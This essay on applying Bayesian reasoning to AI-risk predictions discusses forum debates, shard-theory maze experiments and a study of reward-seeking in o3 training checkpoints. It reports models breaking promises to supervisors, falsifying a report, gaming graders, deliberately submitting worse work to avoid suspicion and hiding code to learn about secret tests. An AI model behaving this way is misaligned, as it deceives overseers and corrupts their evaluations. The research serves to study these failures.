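In the bottom row the likelihood ratio is 1, so the test gives no evidence about whether the theory is true. A researcher who says 30% has risked little. If her prediction and that of a colleague who said 90% both fail, a simple tally counts both failures equally, although the probability of the colleague's theory should fall by about nine times as many percentage points.

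A yes-or-no test also doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large one. Models might side with the grader in 32% of cases or in 2%, and the prediction fails either way. The critic can do better by assigning separate probabilities to near and large misses. Suppose a share between 20% and a third has an 8% chance if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false, while a share below 20% has a 2% chance if the theory is true and a 70% chance if it is false. Then a result of 32% leaves his belief in the theory at about 26%, and a result of 2% cuts it to about 1%. This calculation gives some support to Meehl's leniency towards near misses.

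The hard part of updating is finding the right numbers. The LessWrong post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding* argues that you can find them for a theory only if you can imagine, in some detail, a world where the theory is true. That is easy for a biased coin, but the post suggests that for someone else's theory of superhuman AI, it is probably harder than describing the theory so well that its supporters would think you were one of them.

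If two people use different numbers, the same evidence can move their estimates further apart. Suppose a colleague also starts at 30% but thinks the sign has only a 10% chance of appearing if the theory is true, perhaps because he expects reward-seeking models to hide it. When the sign appears, the critic goes up to 66% and the colleague goes down to 18%. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that a 15% chance of AI doom is therefore a different kind of number from an engineer's estimate of the chance that a bridge will collapse. Engineers broadly agree on how bridges fail, so new data tends to bring their estimates together, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. The best remedy the paper offers is for both sides to agree on precursors, and on what each would mean, before anyone looks for them.

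### When an auxiliary assumption takes the blame

So far the critic has taken the researcher's 90% at face value. But her prediction also needs the models to be capable enough to work out what the grader will reward. Suppose they both think there is a 50% chance of this, and that without it the sign has only a 20% chance even if her theory is true. The chance of the sign if the theory is true is then:

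0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 55%

If the sign is absent, the critic's belief should now fall to about 19% instead of 5%. The failed prediction still counts against the theory, even though, as Duhem pointed out, it does not show which premise is wrong.

The researcher pays for this protection. If the sign appears, belief in her theory rises to only 54%, because she was less committed to it. And if the sign is absent and she keeps her theory anyway, she should now think there is only an 11% chance that the models were capable enough. The critic can check this, for example by asking the models what they think the grader will reward. If they turn out to have known, his belief should fall to 5%, as if she had never had an excuse. If they had no idea, it should go back up to 30%, because the test was not a fair one. (These figures assume that capability makes no difference to the sign if her theory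 is false.)

The excuse becomes a problem if nobody checks it. Suppose the researcher repeats the test a year later, the sign is absent again, and she still doesn't know whether the models are capable enough. Belief falls from 19% to 18%, and further repetitions will barely move it, because a lack of capability would explain all the failures. In practice models improve, so she should become more confident each year that they are capable enough, and the excuse should become less plausible. If she has named the required capability level in advance, everyone will know when the excuse no longer applies.

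### Nobody can count only the confirmations

Before the test, the critic can work out what he will believe afterwards on average. With the 90% figure, the sign has a 41% chance of appearing overall, so his expected belief is:

0.41 × 66% + 0.59 × 5% ≈ 30%

That is exactly where he started. The general version, often called conservation of expected evidence, holds for any numbers that obey the rules of probability:

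P(T) = P(E) × P(T given E) + P(not-E) × P(T given not-E)

So if seeing the sign would raise someone's belief, not seeing it has to lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. The critic's belief has a 59% chance of falling 25 percentage points and a 41% chance of rising 36. It will probably fall, but the expected change is zero because the less likely rise is larger.

A researcher breaks this rule if she takes credit for the full 90% when the sign appears and brings up capability only when it doesn't. A critic who let her do this would end up at either 66% or 19%. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average about 38%, so her theory would gain eight points before anyone had run the test.

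The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to people's future fears in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He described people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, then become much more worried when they try a new, better model. This makes sense if they did not expect AI to improve so fast. But if they can predict that the next model will frighten them, they should probably be more frightened now. One reader drew a limit from the essay: you can't consistently give more than a 50% chance that your belief will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The critic in the example is within this limit, since his belief has a 41% chance of slightly more than doubling.

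In 2024, Turner used conservation of expected evidence against MIRI in the comments on a post about its communications strategy. MIRI's researchers seemed to have become more confident in their theories. Turner argued that if observations had caused this, different observations would have made them less confident, so the theories must have been falsifiable all along. He complained that people sympathetic to MIRI tended to deny this.

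Someone correctly replied that a mathematician can learn something overnight without observing anything new, but Turner had limited his claim to empirical evidence. Another commenter said he had changed his mind because, over the years, he had seen people keep giving invalid arguments about alignment and had come to see more flaws in the approaches they hoped would work. He said this implied predictions, such as that there would continue to be no clear theory of alignment. People can at least check this prediction, but many optimists would make it too, because they don't think a clear theory is necessary.

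### Habryka and Turner on the short term

In a 2023 feedback thread titled *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Turner that pessimists and optimists would probably make the same short-term predictions. Habryka said he expected AI to look pretty great until it explodes, and that this was a core part of why he thought the problem was difficult. Turner replied that "anything can happen before the explosion" is a vulnerability in a theory. He argued that if another theory concentrates its probability on what actually happens, people should drop the one that allowed for any outcome.

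Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a theory that allows for everything can't make any one outcome very likely. If there are ten possible accounts of how next year's models will behave, a vague theory might give each of them 10%, while a bold theory might give one of them 50% and divide the rest equally. If the favoured account comes true, the evidence supports the bold theory by five to one, so Turner is right that vagueness has a drawback. If any other account comes true, the evidence supports the vague theory by nearly two to one.

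Habryka answered that if the two of them made the same short-term predictions, they would get equal credit. The evidence that could distinguish their views would come later, when there was a decent chance that everyone would be dead. He agreed that this "sucks", but said it did not contradict Bayes' rule. If people were still alive in 20 or 30 years, he would happily count that against his view.

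If the predictions are the same, Habryka is right, because the likelihood ratio is 1. Turner denied that they were the same. He said his view of AI risk grew out of the theories he used in everyday AI research, which made so many detailed predictions that his estimate of how hard alignment is changed from week to week.

Two other commenters defended Habryka. One pointed out that Habryka had predicted AI would look great, which is a definite expectation and not a claim that anything could happen, and that he might have based it on something other than his theory of superhuman AI. The other compared Turner to a chess expert who predicts chess moves better than a Go player does and concludes that the Go player must be wrong about Go. This commenter thought that worries about superhuman AI should be judged by the arguments for them. He accepted that if those worries had produced good predictions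 about current models, that shouldn't count in their favour either.

The Go comparison works only if the two theories can be separated. Habryka could accept all of Turner's views about next year's models and still think that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, provided that his reasons concern only superhuman AI. But many arguments for catastrophe rely on general claims about training, such as the claim that a single unified goal is simple for a neural network to learn. Turner replied that anyone who understands training well enough to say what unknown future systems will learn should also be able to make good predictions about present ones. A pessimist can answer Turner by explaining how training will be different in future, but that explanation is an auxiliary assumption that needs its own support.

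Turner's list of failed pessimistic predictions also raises the question of how many separate pieces of evidence it contains. The post on Bayesian updating warns against treating related observations as independent. If your theory didn't predict how well training on human feedback worked for GPT-4, you should be much less surprised when other techniques for steering the same kind of model work too. Suppose three such results are each twice as likely if a theory is false as if it is true. Together they should lower a 30% belief in the theory to about 5% if they are independent, but only to about 18% if the last two follow from the first.

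The post applies this even when a rival theory predicted the later result in advance, and gives activation engineering, the family of techniques that includes Turner's steering vectors, as an example. It makes an exception for a theory that specifically implied the later technique would fail. If Habryka's theory led him to expect the opposite of Turner's steering results, those results should count as separate evidence against the theory.

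### Whether a theory can be unfalsifiable on its own

Kokotajlo and Randall's disagreement about falsifiability was partly about the meaning of the word. Kokotajlo used it for a relation between two theories that predict different things. Randall used Wikipedia's definition, by which a theory is falsifiable if an empirical test can logically contradict it. He imagined one theory that the sky is green, another that it isn't, and a third that it could be either. Looking at the sky will refute the first or the second, but nothing can refute the third. Randall preferred to call two theories indistinguishable if they make all the same predictions.

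Kokotajlo replied that even the third, noncommittal theory can lose support. If it gives a blue sky a 50% chance and a rival theory gives it 100%, seeing a blue sky favours the rival by two to one. He also objected that mainstream cosmology is unfalsifiable by Wikipedia's definition. It allows a tiny chance that you are a Boltzmann brain, a mind assembled by random fluctuations, complete with false memories, and such a mind could have any experience. Randall thought cosmologists could simply assume they are not Boltzmann brains. This is sensible, but it means his definition also depends on auxiliary assumptions.

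Randall's definition does identify a fault that is easy to miss. He extracted predictions from MIRI's first blog post, published in 2007, including that an AI can be charismatic and that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He thought they had aged very well. But no number of failures can disprove a claim that AI *can* do something. As Randall said, if Claude had lacked charisma in 2025, that would not have shown that no AI could be charismatic.

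A prediction of failure is easier to test if it has a deadline. Suppose a theory with a 30% chance of being true predicts that training on human feedback will break down in one of the next ten generations of models, each equally likely, and its rival predicts that it never will. After one generation without a breakdown, the theory's probability falls to 28%. After five it is 18%, and after nine it is 4%. If the theory allows a hundred generations instead of ten, its probability is still 28% after nine. Kokotajlo is right that each uneventful day is evidence against a theory of doom, but if the theory has no deadline, the evidence may be too slight to notice.

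Kokotajlo's version is more useful for deciding how much to change a belief, because a likelihood ratio always compares two theories. In another discussion, one commenter compared AI to a fire in a room with a dog in it. People who predict that the fire will grow and kill the dog can be tested against those who expect it to go out by itself. But a growing fire would not support them over people who expect it to grow and somehow spare the dog. Similarly, MIRI's researchers deserve credit for saying that very powerful AI was coming when most people doubted it, because rapid progress supports their view over the doubters' view. It does little to support them over someone like Barnett, who also expects very powerful AI but thinks that it will probably go well.

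### Hard to test and impossible to test

Calling a theory of doom unfalsifiable can wrongly suggest that it has no content, like the claim that the sky may or may not be green, which fits every possible sky. The claim that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone is testable in principle, because people could refute it by building such an AI and surviving. But that test may be fatal, and people have not yet agreed on a safer one.

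A claim that is hard to test in practice may well be true. A commenter on MIRI's strategy pointed out that long before flying machines existed, Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would be able to fly, because birds showed that flight was possible. The commenter made a similar argument for AI much smarter than people, and thought it was reason enough for caution. Barnett accepted that such AI is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to the much stronger claim, which he attributed to several people at MIRI, that the probability of doom this century is above 80% unless the world pauses AI development.

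High confidence in a prediction that nobody can test directly needs strong indirect evidence. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a quintillion. Physicists are confident about this because they have watched huge numbers of other atoms decay. Barnett made much the same reply about chemical reactions, whose final states are often easier to predict than the steps in between. Chemists have strong evidence that reactions settle into an equilibrium, and he had seen no comparable argument that AI must lead to an equilibrium where everyone dies.

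If no available test can separate a theory from its rivals, a critic who gave it 30% should still give it 30%. He can point out that its supporters have no successful predictions to cite, but he can't treat the missing test as a failed one. To go lower, he needs another reason. Barnett gave one in 2024, when he said that the record of past technologies made doom improbable to begin with. A critic in the discussion about the fire argued that people who believed untested prophecies of doom in the past would have sold all their possessions for nothing. Both are arguments for a low starting probability, and a pessimist can answer them by showing that AI is unlike earlier technologies and earlier prophecies. If that answer persuades the critic, he may go above 30%, still without a test.

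## Deriving a test on current models from a threat model

A theory about superhuman AI predicts nothing about next year's models until someone adds premises that connect the two. Critics can check the derivation most easily if its author writes it down in order:

1. State the claim about superhuman AI.
2. Name the mechanism that would make it true.
3. List the conditions that the mechanism needs.
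4. Find or build a current system that meets them.
5. Work out what a rival theory expects of the same system.
6. Fix the measure, the threshold and the date.
7. Say which premise a failure would count against.

Reward-seeking is a good worked example because researchers have run a large experiment on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model became more reward-seeking as training progressed. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers.

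### From superhuman AI to a model that exists

The claim is that a superhuman reward-seeker would seize control of its own scoring and of anyone who could interfere. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes reward-seekers as safer in many ways than a "classic schemer" that wants the whole world's resources. Each running copy cares only about the reward for its current actions, so the copies generally have no common goal. According to the essay, the risk of losing control would still be enormous once such systems are wildly superhuman. On this view, a test should examine what a single copy does to score well on its own task, and a failure to find copies plotting together would be weak evidence against the threat.

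The proposed mechanism is that reinforcement learning (RL) rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so a habit of working out the grader's criteria increases reward on almost any task. This implies reward-seeking should grow during RL. If models instead learned it from stories about reward-seeking AIs, it should be present before RL starts, and there would be no particular reason to expect it to grow.

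The mechanism requires a model that can represent its grader and has had plenty of RL on tasks like those in the test. In the test, the grader's preferences must conflict with the developer's, because otherwise a reward-seeker and an obedient model behave identically. The model must also believe the conflict is real and not realise it is being tested, which is hard to achieve. When Højmark and colleagues simply stated the conflicting preferences in a prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

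For their current system, the researchers used four checkpoints, or saved copies, taken from early to late in an o3 training run aimed only at capabilities. OpenAI had not given these copies safety training, which could have hidden the tendency if it had been applied. Using them makes the mechanism easier to see, but it means the results do not directly describe any model the public uses.

The researchers changed what a checkpoint believed by training it further on about 4,600 invented memos, news articles and academic papers for each belief. One set might describe OpenAI's automated grader as preferring list comprehensions, a compact Python syntax for building lists, while another describes users as preferring ordinary loops. The documents described only these preferences and never how AI models behave, so the checkpoint had no behaviour to copy.

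Early trials with one party at a time failed in an instructive way. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it read that EU law preferred list comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. It looked like a model that obeyed EU law. The researchers therefore always set two parties against each other and trained a second copy on the reverse. For a style f, and a party that disagrees with the grader, they measured:

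gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other party wants f

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

### What a rival theory expects

Later checkpoints might be better at absorbing documents, or more inclined to act on what they read about any authority. If so, the gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law should change about as much as the gaps that involve the grader. Under the reward-seeking theory, only the gaps that involve the grader should grow.

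The results favoured reward-seeking. The researchers trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for every combination of authority pair, coding style point (of three) and direction of disagreement, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gaps grew for all three pairs that included the grader, while the gaps for the other three stayed flat or changed comparatively little. None of the other explanations the researchers examined, such as longer reasoning giving late checkpoints more chances to remember the documents, adequately explained the change.

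Other rival explanations make the same prediction as reward-seeking, so this experiment can't rule them out. For example, a model might please graders only to protect some other goal, since a low score could lead developers to change it. Højmark and colleagues count this as reward-seeking too, although the two kinds of model might behave very differently once no grader has power over them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that a narrow focus on reward would miss similar motives that are at least as plausible.

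### Choosing a measure before seeing the result

How often a model cheats is the wrong measure of reward-seeking. Alexander Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. His example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) is a boat in a video game that learned to spin in circles for points. The boat was reward-hacking, but it was not seeking reward because it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to rig a test because a grader would probably catch it is seeking reward without hacking.

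A test's result can depend on what is measured. On one set of tests, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote out reasoning about their graders at almost the same rate, in 30–32% of transcripts. But after the checkpoints read the documents, the late one's behaviour changed much more than the early one's. A researcher who had chosen the first measure might have reported that training made no difference.

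The difference is clearest in a test of honesty. A supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a certain editing tool, and the model then finds that it can't finish its coding task without the tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
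|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of the gap comes from how honest it became once it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. The honesty is good behaviour, but it is worrying that it depended on what the model believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late.

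For their main measure, the researchers converted rates to log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

They did this because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, the gap in the honesty test is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

Højmark and colleagues stated their hypothesis clearly, but they predicted only a direction and published the prediction together with the result. The prediction was still riskier than most predictions of direction because they compared the grader's gaps with the others. They could make it riskier still by saying, before OpenAI's next large training run, that the grader's gap will at least double between the first and last checkpoints while the other gaps change by less than a quarter.

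Such a deadline should refer to future models. Apollo Research said in its *Apollo Update May 2026* that it now prioritises research on trends over evaluations, because testing today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". That is true of a single measurement, but if researchers commit to a forecast, results from the next generation can show whether they understood the trend.

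### Deciding what a failure would count against

Because a failed prediction could always be the fault of an auxiliary assumption, the researcher should say beforehand which results would implicate which premise. For the o3 experiment, she might write:

| Result | Premise it would count against |
|---|---|
| The method can't identify a model that researchers trained to please the grader | The gap measures whom a model is trying to please |
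| The model can't recall the documents | The model holds the implanted beliefs |
| All the gaps grow together | The change is specific to graders |
| The model recalls the documents, but the grader's gaps don't grow | This kind of training teaches reward-seeking |

The researchers checked the measure by training three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure correctly identified all three on short Python tasks. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average.

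The researchers blamed that version rather than the measure. They said the original model already favoured the grader, and separate tests had shown that this version learned its role least well. Its gaps had still moved towards users compared with the original model. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that a single measurement can mislead, because the same numbers from an unfamiliar model would have looked like mild reward-seeking. The o3 result is more reliable because it depends on how the gaps changed.

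On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise in o3's gaps was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The researchers don't know why. Those tasks may provoke less reward-seeking, or the checkpoints may have recalled the documents less often. Only the first explanation would limit the theory rather than just the experiment, so it would have helped to set a minimum recall rate below which a result would not count.

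The same question arose when a LessWrong user tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3 during a training course. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. The effect did not appear, as vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026).

This is strong evidence against the claim that any such training produces reward-seekers, but much weaker evidence against the claim that enough of it does, since Olmo 3 may have had too little RL or may not represent its grader clearly. But Højmark and colleagues did not specify a minimum amount of RL, so their supporters can offer this excuse after almost any failure on a smaller model.

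### Which kinds of training should produce reward-seeking

A more detailed theory could predict both whether and when reward-seeking will emerge. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, describes a competition between learning a separate trick for each kind of task and learning to think about what the grader will reward. With only one kind of task, thinking about the grader wins if it starts out more effective and the trick does not catch up, or if the model gets better at it much faster than at the trick.

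Adding more kinds of task to training shifts the balance from task-specific tricks toward reward-seeking, because a trick for one task may be useless on the next, while practice in thinking about graders may help with all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore take over even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The relation is roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking multiplies the variety of tasks needed for it to take over by a roughly constant factor.

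The post's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at one habit never helps with the other. One commenter doubts that general habits would always be easier to learn, because motives tied to a particular kind of task may make the best strategy for it more obvious. The author suggests first checking the assumptions in small language models, by making reward-seeking artificially common and seeing whether it needs less of a head start when training is more varied.

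Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood have since developed a more general framework. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common and compare arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

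This prediction is much more informative than a prediction that more training means more reward-seeking, because it holds computing power fixed. A developer could train one copy of a model on ten kinds of task and another on a thousand, using the same computing power for each. Someone who thinks that only the amount of RL matters would expect the same result from both. Olmo 3's training may have been less varied than o3's, but using that to explain the failed replication would be a retrodiction.

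Other researchers are trying to calculate how fast a behaviour will spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers a common form of RL that compares several attempts at the same task. If a behaviour appears in a share π of the attempts, and those attempts beat the group's average by Ā, each batch of training strengthens it by:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one found in 10% of attempts gains ten times as much per batch as one found in 1%. Beam's developers found that using both a behaviour's frequency before RL and its advantage gave better forecasts than using frequency alone. They compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs, but these were gains in reward on parts of the training that targeted particular principles, not measurements of reward-seeking.

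A trait can also spread without affecting the grade, if attempts that show it tend to score well for some other reason. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation that uses the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change in a population. A trait with no effect on reward became more common if it accompanied good actions and less common if it accompanied bad ones. It could not spread if no action displayed it.

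This gives researchers another way to test the reward-seeking theory. Before a training run, they could measure how often an early checkpoint thinks about its grader and whether it scores better when it does. If it scores no better, the theory should predict that these thoughts will become only slightly more frequent during training, and a large increase would mean that something else is responsible.

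### Coherent goals or a hot mess

Many threat models, including the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depend on an AI that consistently pursues a wrong goal. By contrast, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory in 2023, in which more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so a single goal describes them less well. The two views imply different failures in current models as they become more capable.

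*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests this with a standard statistical formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that says 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, all from variance. The study defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first model scores 0% and the second 100%.

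The researchers found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in a synthetic environment variance became the main source of error as models grew. If this continues, failures of very capable AI would look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of the wrong objective.

The measure's limits affect this conclusion. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes steadier. If bias² falls from 90 to 2 and variance falls from 10 to 8, incoherence rises from 10% to 80%. Bias also does not show that a model has a wrong goal, since a model may give the same wrong date for a battle every time because it learned the date from a bad source.

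Scattered behaviour can also come from one consistent goal. A reward-seeker that guesses differently each time about what its grader wants will act differently each time. The o3 honesty test shows how large this effect could be. Suppose someone pooled equal numbers of runs from the two late copies without knowing that the copies held opposite beliefs about the grader. The model would appear to break its promise at random, in 48% of runs, even though the difference in beliefs accounts for about 61% of the variance. For the early checkpoint, it accounts for only about 3%.

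Someone who expects coherent wrong goals could therefore predict that much of the apparent incoherence in capable models will disappear once researchers control for what the models believe about their graders, and that the share that disappears will grow with further RL. A supporter of the hot-mess theory should expect most of the variance to remain.

### When training on human feedback should break down

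In the 2023 thread where Habryka and Turner argued, someone asked one participant for a prediction they could look back on in 2 to 10 years. He expected training on human feedback to break down in highly agentic, situationally aware and opaque systems, though not through foolish literalism. He described GPT-4 as opaque but not very agentic, with perhaps a medium level of situational awareness.

Three years later, models are much closer to meeting his conditions. Højmark and colleagues collected several examples from other evaluations. Anthropic documented a Claude Mythos model that got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. In about 5%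 of the training episodes it sampled, Anthropic also found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even though the model never mentioned one and the prompt gave it no reason to.

His description of the failures has remained accurate. These models understood what people wanted and did something else. In another case, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, and it gave an even one because data attached to the request indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The problem here was not that the model took the request too literally and missed what the user meant.

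The claim that training on human feedback will break down is harder to assess. He did not define a breakdown, and a few alarming incidents could occur even if the training works nearly all the time. The o3 checkpoints don't test the claim, because they had no safety training that could fail. The closest evidence is a preliminary result from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Their training against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. He expected this pattern, but the study used a different kind of training.

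A fair test would apply the same human-feedback training to models that differ mainly in how well they can tell when someone is evaluating them, then measure misbehaviour, including in situations that look nothing like a test. Someone who thinks this awareness undermines the training might predict that it will cut misbehaviour by 90% in the least aware model but by less than half in the most aware one. Someone who thinks that more capable models understand their instructions better would expect the cut to be at least as large in the more aware models.

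### What a model built to fail can show

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a particular failure. The name comes from the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b that pleased different parties are examples. Højmark and colleagues made them by keeping only the attempts in which the model served its assigned party, and rewriting its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim.

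A model deliberately trained to show a failure can refute a claim that the failure is impossible. For example, a model that bases its behaviour on a grader's wishes disproves the claim that no language model could do so. Researchers can also use such a model to check their instruments, since they know what the correct reading should be. But it provides almost no evidence about how often ordinary training produces the failure. Researchers who train a model to please its grader will probably succeed whether or not reward-seeking ever arises by itself, so their success has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question.

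Højmark and colleagues tested two reward hackers, models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat at coding tasks, and measured how strongly they favoured the grader's coding style. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. Nobody had trained these models to care about coding style, so learning to cheat seems to have made them more sensitive to graders in general. The two results differ too much to assume that a third model would react in the same way.

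The o3 checkpoints are better evidence about ordinary training, because OpenAI was trying to make the model more capable, not to make it seek reward. The model's tendency to act on the artificial beliefs was not itself artificial, so the study supports the claim that RL can produce reward-seeking as a side effect. How much reward-seeking remains after a developer's usual safety training is a separate question.

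Searching for failures in an unmodified model causes a related problem, because it can be unclear whether a model that fails less often is safer or the researchers didn't find a scenario that would make it fail. Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates from one of its own searches because it was looking for interesting failures and adjusted many of the scenarios to the particular models it was testing. Researchers who predict failure rates should therefore fix the scenarios before anyone sees how the new model behaves in them.

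*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research on whether AI systems scheme. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory, and it urges those who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes. The best-known ape was Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose signing at first seemed to include simple sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed the video recordings, he found that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts and often copying their signs.

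The o3 study meets these standards fairly well. Højmark and colleagues stated a hypothesis and a mechanism, included authorities other than the grader as controls, and relied on rates from hundreds of runs. They labelled their most striking transcripts as cherry-picked. They also defined reward-seeking by how behaviour changes, which makes it less tempting to read human feelings into what a model writes.

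Their documents may still have prompted the models somewhat as Nim's teachers prompted him. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents, and the researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. They could test this by training another copy on documents that discuss honesty and promises at the same length but never mention what anyone rewards.

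## Research agendas that recorded their predictions

Turner, who criticised other people's theories of AI for predicting failures that never came, has recorded predictions from his own. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, the view that a trained network has many motivations, or shards, each triggered by particular situations, instead of one goal that it pursues everywhere. Turner conceded that "theory" may have been the wrong word because they were not yet making precise predictions, but he offered an informal one. If a network learned to solve mazes whose exits were always red and always in the right half, he expected that it might learn one tendency to go right and another to approach red things, and that the situation would determine which had more influence.

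### Shard theory in a maze

His team tested the idea on a small network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. The team concentrated on the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, which it called the decision square.

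Around the beginning of March 2023, shortly before the team published anything, Turner posted a questionnaire titled *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under his username, TurnTrout. He asked readers to put probabilities on dozens of possible findings. Members of the team had already written down their own predictions. Turner promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches, and to publish a retrospective with the team's answers. The retrospective does not seem to have appeared, so outsiders know only the predictions that the team chose to mention later.

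One question was whether the network would turn out to have a single goal, several goals triggered by context, or something weirder than either. Four readers gave figures:

| Reader | Single goal | Several goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Across about 5,000 mazes, they used three distances to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. They concluded that the network had several goals, and that which one it pursued depended on the situation rather than chance.

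Reader D was wrong, but the other three had put the probability of a single goal at 10% or less. They already expected the result, so for them it was weak evidence for shard theory. Turner wrote that the mouse's behavior contradicted the view that training selects whatever gets the most reward and that everything else is a tie-breaker. A commenter asked whether anyone actually holds that view.

It is also unclear whether "several goals" beat "something weirder". The team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and for a while it dismissed mazes where the mouse went to neither as exceptions. In a forum post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) admitted that this was a mistake and that the network's goals were richer than those two. Readers A and C could reasonably claim the exceptions as support for their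 answer.

A prediction about distance was riskier. In standard reinforcement learning, a reward is worth less the longer it takes to reach. If the cheese gives a reward of 10 and each step multiplies its value by γ, a number slightly below 1, then cheese n steps away is worth:

10 × γⁿ

The value of the cheese depends only on how many steps it takes to reach. Cheese two squares away behind a wall, but twelve steps away by the path, is worth the same as cheese twelve steps down an open corridor. But based on shard theory, Turner expected the mouse to be more attracted to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the path was equally long. He proposed only one behavioural experiment before the project began, and it was to test this prediction.

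The first analysis supported his prediction. A reader then warned that the team's distance measures might be correlated, which can make regression results misleading. The team found a correlation of 0.886 between the two distances relevant to this finding. When it repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. The team lowered its confidence in the finding, and Turner said that, in light of this, he would not have made it a headline result.

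Mini and colleagues later examined 13 networks that differed in where the cheese had been during training. In all 13, a shorter path to the cheese made the mouse more likely to reach it. Straight-line distance had the predicted effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one, and some of the nine predicted effects were very small. The main text of their paper still says that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, but the appendix is more cautious and summarizes the evidence better.

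The team also reported a prediction that was clearly wrong. It expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the decision square was near the top-right corner, because that situation was more like training, but the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The team said it was confused and suspected a statistical artefact. Its later analysis supported that suspicion, since the sign of the effect changed depending on which other distances the analysis included. The defence was fair, because the later analysis could have shown that the effect was real.

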